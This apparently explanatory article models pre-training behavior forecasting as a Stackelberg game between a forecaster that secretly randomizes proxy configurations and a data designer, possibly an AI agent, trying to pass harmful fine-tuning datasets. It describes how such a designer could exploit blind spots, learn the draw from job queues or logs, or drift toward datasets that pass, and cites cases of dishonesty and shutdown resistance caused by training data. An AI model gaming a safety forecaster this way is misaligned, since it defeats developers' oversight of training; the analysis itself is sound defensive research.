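# Randomized behavior forecasts against a strategic data designer: Stackelberg and security-game models

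## The forecast, the data designer and what each is assumed to know

Pre-training behavior forecasting is the attempt to predict how a language model will behave after training on a particular dataset, before anyone runs the training. A dataset goes in. Out comes a prediction, for instance that a model trained on this data would deceive users in 12% of test conversations, and from the prediction follows a verdict: accept the dataset or reject it. ("Pre-training" here only means "before training". Researchers also use "pretraining" for the first and largest phase of building a language model, but most work on these forecasts concerns fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that adapts an existing model to some purpose.)

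People want such forecasts because data can change a model in ways that a reader of the data would not expect. Models fine-tuned on code with security holes have become broadly misaligned, even in conversations unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on sequences of numbers have developed a preference for pandas. Developers mostly discover such changes when they audit the finished model. By then, they have paid for the training run and the misaligned model already exists.

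The *data designer*, a person or an AI system, writes or selects the data. The *forecaster* makes the prediction and accepts or rejects the dataset. The *target model* trains on the data if the forecaster accepts it. The problem arises when the designer knows how the forecaster works and wants a harmful dataset to pass. One possible defence is for the forecaster to pick one of several forecasting procedures at random, in secret, for each dataset. Whether this improves safety depends on the procedures and on what the designer knows.

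### Three ways to make a forecast

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the task as a function, $P = \Psi(D, M_0)$. The estimator $\Psi$ takes a dataset $D$ and a model $M_0$ that has not yet trained on it, and returns a probability $P$ that the model will show some unwanted behavior after training. There are roughly three ways to build $\Psi$.

The most direct method is to fine-tune a small proxy model on the dataset, give it test prompts, and have a judge (usually another language model) score the answers. *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to measure the effects of datasets. Each behavior has a written rubric and between 75 and 96 test prompts. A judge gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, and the dataset counts as causing the behavior only if the average score after training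 lies above the 95% confidence interval of the score before training. A forecaster who uses a proxy hopes that the effect depends more on the data than on the model. The paper offers some support for this: 82% of the effects found in a model of 1.7 billion parameters also appeared in one eight times larger.

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less compute than the proxy run, but it predicts how well a model will perform rather than how it will behave. The method runs only the first 100 steps of training and records ten measurements, such as how fast the training error falls. A predictor trained on past runs combines these with fourteen descriptors of the dataset to estimate a benchmark score, which is not a safety forecast. Luo and colleagues distinguish this prediction, a continuous number, from the go/no-go decision, which depends on a threshold the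 user sets separately. The same distinction applies to behavior forecasts, so two forecasters with the same estimator but different thresholds may accept different datasets.

A second way skips training altogether and reads the data's effect on the model's activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Wang and colleagues run the not-yet-trained model over every example in the dataset, record the activations at the last token of each example, and average them, which gives one vector $h^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$ of the model. Then they put test questions to the same model ("What is your favorite animal?") and, while it computes the answer, shift its activations $a^{(l)}$ in the direction of the data:

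$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

The forecast is the share of shifted answers that show the behavior. On a 14-billion-parameter model, computing it took about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning, and the forecast got the direction of change right for three of four hidden preferences. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is a weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a forecaster must choose $\alpha$ before the trained model is available for comparison.

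A language model can also make the forecast. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), by Yueh-Han Chen, Bruce Lee, Ilia Sucholutsky and Tomek Korbak, an AI system reads the fine-tuning dataset and gives a probability for each failure on a list. The paper's benchmark has more than 5,000 of these forecasting questions, covering 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues think many failures can be predicted this way, but not yet reliably enough to guide the choice of training data in practice.

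(All three differ from forecasting a run that is already under way. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, show language models the first fifth of a training run and ask how the loss or reward curve will continue. By then training has started, and a loss curve is not a behavior.)

Each of the three forecasts is a family of procedures. A proxy forecast can change with the choice of small model, its starting weights, the training settings, the sample of data, the test prompts and the judge. An activation forecast can change with $\alpha$, and a reading forecast with the reader and its instructions. A complete set of these choices is a *proxy configuration*. The term covers all three families, although only the first trains a proxy. The *pool* is the set of configurations from which the forecaster may choose, including at random.

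### Who writes the data

The data designer needs to be named separately because AI agents are starting to design training data that careful humans would otherwise write. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on work from Anthropic's Fellows Program in which AI agents took over a piece of safety research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each group of five received one failure to fix, such as deception or sycophancy, and worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, search the web, propose a training method together with its data, train a small target model for about half an hour, see its score and try again. A run produced roughly 150 scored methods, far more than a human could check by rerunning them.

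Chen and colleagues included several checks. One monitor reads the code and enforces three rules about the data, which must not imitate the agent itself or another frontier model, include benchmark data, or use examples generated by a larger model. Another monitor compares the code with the agent's written description. A hidden benchmark, which the agents are not told about, tests whether the improvement is real. These are sensible precautions against cheating on the score, but a dataset could obey all three rules, match its description, and still change the model in ways no benchmark covers. The forecaster's job is to identify such datasets before training.

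Side effects of this sort have already occurred in a commercial model. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that it had trained the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. The company found that this training had "inadvertently contributed" to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business, Opus 4.8 no longer showed this misconduct, but it earned less because it fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals. Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a dataset. Anthropic writes of "training" and "training environments", which might mean reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) rather than a fixed file of examples. A forecaster who expects a fixed file could do less about reinforcement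 learning.

The business training was an accident, though, and nobody was trying to get it past a forecaster. Accidents are the easier case because what goes wrong in them is unrelated to the forecaster's particular weaknesses. A forecaster that catches most accidents in a test collection should also catch most future accidents of the same kind. This no longer holds when a designer is trying to pass, because the designer will look for the datasets that the forecaster gets wrong.

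Ye and colleagues used software to search for datasets that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behavior. They found 6,575 across eight behaviors, including resistance to shutdown and threats against the user. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample named a behavior the data caused in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and a frontier language model did so in 86%. These results give some idea of how much a forecaster can learn by reading the data. They are almost no evidence of how hard it would be to get past a forecaster who trains proxies, because every dataset in the collection had already shown its effect in a small fine-tuned model.

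An intermediate case may turn out to be the common one. Suppose an automated researcher with no ill intent submits 150 proposals, and only accepted proposals earn a score. The accepted proposals will include any harmful ones that the forecaster misjudges as safe. If the agent builds each new proposal on its last successes, it will drift towards the kinds of proposal the forecaster misjudges, even though neither the agent nor any person intended this. The forecaster cannot easily tell this drift from malice, and arguably does not need to, because the analysis only requires that something selects datasets for passing.

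### Misses, false alarms and the worst case

A forecaster can fail by accepting a harmful dataset or by rejecting a harmless one. The *miss rate* for a particular harmful dataset is the probability that the forecaster accepts it, and the *false alarm rate* is the probability that the forecaster rejects a harmless dataset. The average miss rate over many datasets is a reasonable summary when the harm is accidental, but it is close to useless against a designer. The more useful measure against a designer is the *soundness error*, which is the highest miss rate the designer can achieve with any dataset available to it when it knows how the forecaster chooses among configurations but not which one the forecaster chose this time. The term comes from the theory of interactive proofs, where it means the best chance a cheating prover has of getting a false statement accepted.

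Suppose the designer can produce 100 different harmful datasets. Configuration A misses 5 of them, and configuration B misses 10 others. Each configuration always gives the same verdict on the same dataset. A rejects 3% of harmless datasets and B rejects 7%. The forecaster can always use A, always use B, or secretly toss a fair coin each time to choose between them.

| Forecaster's choice | Average miss rate | Soundness error | False alarm rate |
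|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5% | 100% | 3% |
| Always B | 10% | 100% | 7% |
| Secret coin toss | 7.5% | 50% | 5% |

Configuration A looks excellent on average, but a designer who knows the forecaster uses it will pass every time by submitting one of the five datasets. With the coin toss, the designer's best dataset passes half the time, which is better but still poor. But the coin toss does worse than A on the average miss rate and on false alarms, so a forecaster who worries only about accidents should not use it here.

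False alarms also matter because a forecaster can achieve a soundness error of zero by rejecting everything, which would make it useless.

The soundness error is the worst miss rate over every dataset the designer could produce. The forecaster does not have a list of those datasets, only a test collection. If the worst miss rate in the collection is 50%, and the designer could produce the dataset where it occurs, the true soundness error is at least 50% and may be much higher.

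### The enemy knows the system

The definition of soundness error assumes that the designer knows a lot. Cryptographers have long made a similarly generous assumption about their enemies. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system should not depend on secrecy and that no harm should follow if the enemy got hold of it. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system" in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can easily replace, stays secret. The system itself is slow and expensive to replace, and too many people handle it to keep it secret. One of them may take a bribe, or the enemy may capture a machine.

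A forecaster who randomizes has three things it might try to hide:

- the *method*, meaning the pool, the workings of each configuration and the threshold;
- the *mixture*, meaning the probabilities with which the forecaster chooses from the pool;
- the *draw*, meaning the configuration that it actually chose for this dataset.

Only the draw can serve as the key. The method is in research papers and code repositories, and replacing it takes months of research. It is reasonable to assume that an AI designer has read those papers, since the agents of Chen and colleagues begin with a literature survey and search the web again before every proposal. The mixture is also a poor secret, because if the forecaster computes the best probabilities from the pool and the stakes, a designer who knows both can compute them too. The draw takes only one random number, and the forecaster can generate a new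 one for every dataset.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the forecaster can still keep some details secret but must not count on that secrecy when working out how safe the scheme is. Governments keep some of their military ciphers secret as well as the keys, and a designer who does not know the method will presumably do worse than one who does. The hidden benchmark of Chen and colleagues is a useful secret of this sort, but it is the same benchmark every time, so a single leak would spoil it for all later proposals.

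The analogy with cipher keys has a serious limit. A modern key has too many possible values to guess, whereas a pool might have only ten configurations. If each configuration has some harmful dataset that it always misses, a designer who targets the most likely configuration succeeds at least one time in ten, even if the draw stays secret. Randomizing can therefore make the designer's success uncertain, and perhaps unlikely, but with a pool of realistic size the chance of success will not be negligible in the cryptographer's sense.

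### The nearest published games

A limited search found no published solution to this exact game, in which a forecaster commits to a mixture over ways of predicting a model that does not exist yet and a designer responds by choosing the training data. Several close relatives are Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, describes one in which a learner commits to a spam filter and a spammer, having seen how the filter classifies messages, writes ones that are harder to detect. In *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019), the follower sees the weights of a finished regression model and then alters the inputs the model will receive. In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024), two regulators lead by setting requirements and a model builder follows.

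*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) is the closest in one respect, because both the learner and the party that generates the data randomize their moves. But its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and neither player commits first as a leader. Applying results from this literature to forecasts therefore requires some care about the order of moves and what each player observes.

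In the made-up example, the coin toss halved the soundness error because no dataset was on both lists of misses. If even one dataset were on both lists, and A and B each accepted it every time, the designer would submit it and the soundness error would return to 100%. Real pools will lie somewhere between these two cases, which raises the question of when a secret draw lowers the soundness error.

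## Writing the situation down as a game

Whether a secret draw lowers the soundness error depends on which datasets each configuration misses, so the model starts with a table of how often each configuration misses each dataset. The configurations in the pool are numbered $k = 1, 2, \dots, K$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of harmful datasets that the designer can produce. The table entry $e(k,d)$ is the probability that configuration $k$ accepts dataset $d$. Acceptance is probabilistic because the proxy's answers and the judge's scores can vary from run to run.

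The forecaster chooses a mixture $p$, which gives each configuration a probability $p(k)$. Against a particular dataset, the miss rate of the mixture is a weighted average:

$$m(p,d) = \sum_{k} p(k)\, e(k,d)$$

A designer who knows $p$ and the table, but not the draw, will submit the dataset with the highest $m(p,d)$. Game theorists call this the designer's *best response*. The miss rate it achieves is the soundness error of the mixture, $S(p)$, and the forecaster wants the mixture that makes $S(p)$ as low as possible:

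$$S^* = \min_{p}\, \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}}\, \sum_{k} p(k)\, e(k,d)$$

In this invented example, the pool has two configurations, A and B, and the designer can produce three harmful datasets. Each entry is a miss rate.

| Forecaster's choice | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Always B | 20% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
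| A 40%, B 60% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 44% |

The last row is the best the forecaster can do. Using A more often would make dataset 1 more attractive to the designer, and using B more often would do the same for dataset 2. With two configurations, one can find this balance by hand, and a later section covers the calculation for larger pools.

### What each side wants

In this simplest version, the designer wants acceptance, the forecaster wants to avoid misses, and nothing else matters to either. That makes the game *zero-sum*: whatever one side gains, the other loses. A fuller version gives the designer a reward $v(d)$ if dataset $d$ passes and a penalty $c(d)$ if the forecaster catches it. The forecaster suffers a loss $L(d)$ from each harmful dataset it accepts, plus a cost $F(p)$ from the harmless datasets that it wrongly rejects:

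$$U_{\text{designer}} = m(p,d)\,v(d) - \bigl(1 - m(p,d)\bigr)\,c(d)$$

$$U_{\text{forecaster}} = -\,m(p,d)\,L(d) - F(p)$$

The penalty for false alarms depends on the mixture but not on the designer's dataset, so it changes which mixture the forecaster prefers without changing how the designer responds to a given mixture. The game moves meaningfully away from zero-sum when the two sides rank the datasets differently. For example, a designer might care most about a subtle change that the forecaster considers a nuisance, and little about one that the forecaster considers a disaster.

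The usual solution for such games is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) defines it by three conditions. The follower picks a best response to every mixture the leader might announce. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The leader, anticipating these responses, announces the mixture that is best for itself.

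The rule about ties can matter a great deal. In a small game from the same paper, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, the leader plays Top, which gives it a payoff one higher than Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower then plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin toss between Top and Bottom, the follower's expected payoff is 0.5 from either reply. The leader's expected payoff is 2.5 if the follower picks Right and 0.5 if it picks Left.

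The leader can break the follower's tie by playing Bottom 51% of the time. The follower then strictly prefers Right, and the leader still gets 2.49. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues) describes this small adjustment as the standard justification for the friendly tie rule, under which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The paper contrasts this with the *weak* Stackelberg equilibrium, which drops that rule.

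Ties matter only when datasets cause different losses, since under the soundness error alone, two datasets with the same miss rate hurt the forecaster equally. Suppose that every configuration misses datasets 1 and 2 equally often and the designer values them equally, but dataset 2 does far more damage. The two datasets then have the same miss rate for every $p$, so the forecaster can't make the designer prefer dataset 1 by adjusting $p$ and should assume that the designer submits dataset 2.

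### Who knows what, and when

The same table gives different results depending on what the designer knows when it submits.

| Timing | What the designer knows | Miss rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed public configuration | The forecaster always uses B | 60% |
| Public mixture, hidden draw | A 40%, B 60% | 44% |
| Public mixture, visible draw | The configuration drawn this time | 68% |
| Simultaneous choice | Neither the mixture nor the draw | 44% |

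If the designer can see the draw, it submits dataset 1 when the forecaster draws A and dataset 2 when the forecaster draws B, so it succeeds 40% × 80% + 60% × 60% = 68% of the time. The forecaster would do better by always using B. In general, randomizing never beats the best single configuration when the designer can see the draw. Korzhyk and colleagues make the same distinction for guards and attackers. Committing to a distribution over patrols differs from randomly choosing a patrol to commit to, because an attacker who observes the second kind of commitment knows the actual patrol.

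In the simultaneous case, the designer has to guess, so it randomizes too. If it submits dataset 1 with probability 40% and dataset 2 with probability 60%, it passes 44% of the time whichever configuration the forecaster uses. A designer that knows the forecaster's mixture doesn't need to randomize, because some single dataset always does at least as well as any mix.

Being the leader in this game has little to do with the clock. In practice the dataset usually arrives first, and only then does the forecaster draw a configuration and run it. The forecaster still leads, provided it settled its mixture beforehand and sticks to it. So the question of which row of the table applies comes down to some mundane facts about the review process:

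- Can the designer still change the dataset after the draw? If it can, and it learns the draw, the hidden draw has become a visible one.
- Can the designer see the forecaster's computers? An AI agent that works on the same cluster might learn from a job queue or a log file which proxy is training.
- Can the designer work out the mixture, either from a published policy or by doing the forecaster's calculation itself?
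- Does the forecaster keep to the draw? If staff who like a dataset can rerun the forecast until it passes, the real miss rate will be higher than the announced mixture implies.

A secret but fixed configuration, like the hidden benchmark of Chen and colleagues, moves to the first row of the table once it leaks.

### Earlier games between learners and adversaries

Machine-learning researchers have written down games of this general kind since at least 2004, mostly about spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a Classifier and an Adversary. The Adversary can alter malicious messages but loses utility for every feature it changes, since a spammer gains nothing from an email that no longer sells the product. It therefore alters a message only when getting it through is worth more than the utility lost. The Classifier loses utility for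 misclassified messages and for each feature it measures.

Dalvi and colleagues proved that this game has a Nash equilibrium in the special case where each possible alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but computing an equilibrium in general was intractable. The number of possible strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features, and the best general algorithms then known took time exponential in the number of strategies. So instead of solving for an equilibrium, they gave each player one move. The Adversary finds the lowest-cost alterations that fool a classifier that does not account for the Adversary, and the Classifier then adapts to those alterations. They report that the adapted classifier can greatly outperform an ordinary one at detecting spam. Unlike the forecaster, however, the Classifier moves last.

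Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, put the learner first. The learner commits to a filter with settings $w$. The *data generator*, which stands for everyone who sends email, observes $w$ and changes its future messages from the old sample $D$ to a new one, $D'$. This gives an optimization problem with two levels:

$$\min_{w}\, \max_{D' \in R(w)}\, \theta_{\text{learner}}(w, D'), \qquad R(w) = \arg\min_{D''}\, \theta_{\text{generator}}(w, D'')$$

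The inner problem, on the right, is to find the messages that minimize the generator's objective $\theta_{\text{generator}}$ for a given filter. This objective includes a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the old and new messages. In the outer problem, the learner chooses the filter in anticipation of that response. Brückner and Scheffer use the $\max$ to handle ties cautiously. If several responses suit the generator equally well, the learner prepares for the one that hurts the learner most.

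Two-level problems are hard to solve even when everything in them is linear. To make theirs easier, Brückner and Scheffer assume that the generator's loss is smooth and convex, and that it can move messages freely in the filter's feature space. They can then write the generator's response as an equation and add it to the learner's problem as a constraint. Standard software can solve the resulting problem, although it may find only a local optimum. The forecaster's problem doesn't need this reformulation if the list of datasets is finite, because the miss rate is a weighted average of known numbers.

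They used four email collections, the largest with 169,612 messages. They trained each method on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, tested it on the later messages in chronological order, and repeated this 20 times. In their best version, the generator's goals conflict with the learner's but are not the exact opposite. This version did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It did about as well as a method that assumes simultaneous moves, with significantly better results in 16 comparisons and significantly worse results in 14.

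Brückner and Scheffer showed that a filter trained against an imagined opponent works better as email changes over the years. On the collection that spanned only a few months, most of the methods performed about equally well. The experiment doesn't test what happens when an opponent has seen the filter, because the senders of those emails had never encountered any of these classifiers.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a similar order of moves in decisions about people. A Jury publishes a classifier, and a Contestant reads it and then changes his own attributes at some cost. In the paper's example, a school admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' house, which correlates with success at school until parents start buying books that nobody reads. The Jury's payoff is the probability that it classifies the Contestant correctly according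 to his *original* attributes. The Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the change, so he will change his attributes to turn a rejection into an acceptance whenever that costs less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues give the Jury an efficient method for getting arbitrarily close to the best possible classifier when the cost of reaching a state depends only on that state, not on how the Contestant got there. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. They also argue against relying on a secret classifier, because information about it leaks and outsiders can often reconstruct it from its decisions.

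Changing a dataset can change what the target model learns, whereas buying books in the school example doesn't make a student any better. This difference helps the forecaster, because a designer who alters a harmful dataset until it passes may end up with a harmless one, which the forecaster is right to accept. Only datasets that remain harmful therefore belong in $\mathcal{D}$.

In all three of these games, the learner settles on a single classifier. The idea of committing to a mixture comes mainly from work on physical security.

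### If the designer leads

Brückner and Scheffer mention other models in which the data generator moves first and the learner adapts. The attacker is also the leader in some work on *data poisoning*, where it tampers with training data so that the trained model makes mistakes later. This order of moves is natural when the only response to the attacker is the training run, which processes whatever data it receives.

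If the designer in the example had to reveal one dataset before the forecaster chose a configuration, the forecaster would use B against dataset 1 and A against dataset 2, and would miss either dataset only 20% of the time. The designer's best choice would therefore change from a dataset that often fools one configuration to dataset 3, which passes 40% of the time against both.

A forecaster can't count on this advantage, though. It receives the file before forecasting but doesn't know which column of the table the file belongs to. If it did, it would know that the dataset is harmful and could reject it without forecasting. The designer leads with respect to the training run and follows with respect to the forecaster's mixture, and the second relationship determines the soundness error.

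### What commitment is worth

Committing to a mixed strategy first does not hurt the leader, even though the opponent can adapt to it. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who commits to a mixture gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. To see why, suppose the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The leader can commit to the mixture it plays in the Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium reply is still among its best responses, so the leader gets at least its Nash payoff, and it may find another commitment with a higher payoff. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) extends the analysis to a broader class of games, in which any blend of two strategies is itself a strategy.

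The guarantee depends on the leader being able to randomize. In the example, a forecaster that commits to a single configuration has a miss rate of 60%, compared with 44% in the simultaneous game.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that if the leader's best commitment is a pure strategy, such as always using configuration B, then, barring accidental ties, that strategy and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the leader would have a better answer to the follower's reply and could gain by mixing in a little of it without causing the follower to switch, so the original commitment would not have been the best. Leading therefore gives the forecaster more than every Nash equilibrium only if its best commitment is a mixed strategy.

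In zero-sum games, leading brings no extra gain at all. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the lowest miss rate that the forecaster can guarantee equals the highest that the designer can guarantee with a mixture $q$ over datasets:

$$\min_{p}\, \max_{d}\, \sum_{k} p(k)\, e(k,d) \;=\; \max_{q}\, \min_{k}\, \sum_{d} q(d)\, e(k,d)$$

This is why the public mixture and the simultaneous game both gave 44%. A forecaster that cares only about the soundness error loses nothing by publishing its mixture, as long as the draw stays hidden. The same holds if it also cares about false alarms, because the designer's harmful dataset doesn't affect them.

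### When the designer never learned the mixture

If the two sides value datasets differently, the best commitment may be a poor strategy against a designer who hasn't observed it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2010) and the longer 2011 paper by Korzhyk and colleagues give a condition that rules this out.

Korzhyk and colleagues work with *security games*, in which a defender covers some targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Some resources cover a set of targets together, which the paper calls a *schedule*. For example, an air marshal who flies out and back covers both flights. Their condition is that any part of a schedule is also a schedule, so a guard who can cover two targets can also cover just one of them. If this holds and the attacker attacks only one target, every Stackelberg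 strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender can then play a Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker has been watching. The defender also doesn't need to worry about which Nash equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

They also give an example where the condition fails. One guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker has no interest in targets 3 and 4, and the defender would much rather see an attack on target 1 than on target 2. If the attacker can observe the mixture, the defender covers targets 1 and 2 half the time, which makes target 1 just attractive enough for the attacker to choose, and gets a payoff of 9.5. In the simultaneous game, the defender gains nothing by guarding targets 3 and 4, so it always covers targets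 1 and 2. The attacker then attacks target 2, and the defender gets −2.

In the forecasting game, each harmful dataset is a target, and each configuration is a schedule that covers the datasets it catches. The condition would then require that for every configuration, the forecaster could use a version that catches only a chosen part of those datasets. To do this, the forecaster would have to reliably accept datasets that its own proxy had flagged. Korzhyk and colleagues point out the same difficulty with air marshals, who could in principle travel as ordinary passengers on one leg of a trip but would have to commit to not intervening if that flight were hijacked. The condition probably fails for most forecasting pools.

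That doesn't matter if the forecaster cares only about the soundness error, since the zero-sum result needs no condition on schedules. For other payoffs, Korzhyk and colleagues tested many settings, generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three simultaneous attacks, this failure was much more common. A designer who submits several datasets at once resembles the attacker in those games, so the 6% figure doesn't apply to that case. Random payoffs are also only a rough guide to real forecasting pools, which nobody has measured in these terms.

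Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game for a defender who is unsure whether the attacker can observe the mixture. In this game, the attacker observes it with some probability. A strategy that is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium choice whatever that probability is. Otherwise, the best mixture can depend on the probability, and they leave efficient ways of computing it to future work.

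### Is the designer too well informed?

A common objection to all these models is that real adversaries know less and calculate worse than assumed. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider it unrealistic in security to assume that both sides know each other's payoffs, since adversaries try to hide information. They write that an attacker with perfect knowledge almost never exists in practice, "except perhaps for insiders". They propose that the defender assign probabilities to what the attacker knows and wants, then choose the best defence given that uncertainty.

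The exception for insiders matters a lot here, because an automated researcher that designs data inside an AI company, with access to the company's code and papers, is about as close to an insider as a designer can get. It also doesn't need to know the forecaster's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that a follower in a Stackelberg game needs only the leader's mixture and its own payoffs to respond well, whereas in a simultaneous game it has to reason about what the leader wants.

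The designer will not know $e(k,d)$ exactly and will not search all of $\mathcal{D}$. For the soundness error, these limits can only help the forecaster, because $S(p)$ is already the highest miss rate over all datasets. But a limited adversary can still do a lot of damage. When Rios Insua and colleagues tested a spam filter against a spammer who could make only one small change to each message, the share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%.

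This pessimism is a disadvantage when the designer is uninformed. In the example, a designer who picks one of the three datasets blindly passes 42.7% of the time against the 40/60 mixture, but only 40% of the time against a forecaster who always uses B. The mixture therefore raises a blind designer's pass rate by 2.7 percentage points, but lowers an informed designer's by 16. On these numbers, the mixture is the better choice if the chance of facing an informed designer is more than one in seven.

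Brückner and Scheffer found a disadvantage of this kind in their data. One version of their filter assumed that the generator wants to hurt the learner as much as possible. That version won 9 comparisons and lost 48 against their best version, which gave the generator more realistic goals. This is some evidence against assuming the worst about an opponent's *goals*, though the worst-case version also needed a different solution method, which may explain part of the gap. It is little evidence for or against assuming that the opponent is well informed, because in both versions the generator sees the filter before it responds.

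When the game isn't zero-sum, assuming a well-informed designer can be too optimistic. In the example with four targets, the defender got 9.5 because the attacker knew the mixture and so chose target 1. An attacker who hadn't seen the mixture might attack target 2, and the defender would get −2.5. A forecaster that plans to steer the designer towards less harmful datasets therefore relies on the designer knowing the forecaster's mixture.

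The assumption about what the forecaster knows is more worrying. To choose the best $p$, the forecaster needs $e(k,d)$ for every dataset in $\mathcal{D}$, but a real forecaster has only its test collection.

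## Measuring which proxy configurations miss which datasets

A forecaster can estimate the miss rates $e(k,d)$ by experiment. It collects datasets, trains the target model on each, and labels a dataset harmful if the trained model shows the unwanted behavior. It then runs every configuration several times on every harmful dataset, with fresh randomness each time, and counts the acceptances. If configuration $k$ accepts dataset $d$ in 3 of 10 runs, the estimate of $e(k,d)$ is 30%. Running the same configurations on harmless datasets gives the false alarm rates.

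Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a miss rate. A true rate of 50% could easily come out as 30% or 70%, and a configuration that catches a dataset in all ten runs could still have a true miss rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence). Even at ten runs for each pair, testing ten configurations on 100 datasets takes 10,000 proxy runs. That is a lot of work but feasible, since *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 20,000 training runs, with models of up to 1 billion parameters.

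Labeling the datasets may take more compute than the proxy runs, because each label requires training the target. If the target is a very large model, the forecaster will probably have to train a smaller stand-in instead, and any dataset that harms only the large model will then be labeled "harmless". The benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* covers 17 target models and 32 datasets, which gives an idea of how many labels researchers have collected so far.

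Proxy configurations can differ in model family, model size, starting weights, random seed, learning rate, training length, data sample, test prompts and judge, and some skip training altogether. For each difference, the forecaster needs to know whether it changes which datasets the proxy misses or only adds noise.

### Telling noise from blind spots

Suppose that configurations A and B each accept 30% of harmful datasets on average. If they have the same blind spot, both accept the same 30% of the datasets and catch all the others. If their blind spots don't overlap, no dataset passes both. If the acceptances are pure noise, every dataset has a 30% chance of passing either configuration and a 9% chance of passing both. The forecaster can measure the overlap by comparing the share that passes both with the share it would expect if the misses were unrelated:

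$$C(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} e(A,d)\,e(B,d) \;-\; \bar{e}(A)\,\bar{e}(B)$$

Here $N$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{e}$ is a configuration's average miss rate. In the example, $C$ is 0.21 if A and B share the same blind spot, −0.09 if they have separate ones, and 0 if their misses are noise. But $C$ is also 0 if A and B have fixed blind spots that overlap only by chance, so the forecaster has to rerun each configuration on the same datasets to see whether its verdicts change.

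Ye and colleagues did such reruns with one of their *auditors*, language models that read a dataset and pick the behavior it causes from a list. They asked the auditor about each dataset eight times, with the options in a new order each time. A single answer had a reliability of 0.67, so about a third of the variation in single answers was noise. Averaging the eight answers raised the reliability to 0.94. Two auditors with identical blind spots and this much noise would show a correlation of only 0.67, so without reruns a forecaster could easily mistake the noise for a difference between configurations.

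Changing the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and other chance elements of a run, can also reverse a verdict. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Five became significantly more misaligned than copies trained on secure code, but three of them did so with only one seed.

Ye and colleagues found something similar when they retrained their original small model on 540 datasets from an extended version of their collection. Only 66% of the datasets met the same strict test again, so a proxy identical to the target except for the seed would have missed about a third of them. Selection explains part of this, since a dataset with a weak effect enters the collection only if it passes the first run by chance. The old and new scores correlated at 0.96, and the datasets that dropped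 out mostly had weak effects, so a small change in score was enough to make them fail.

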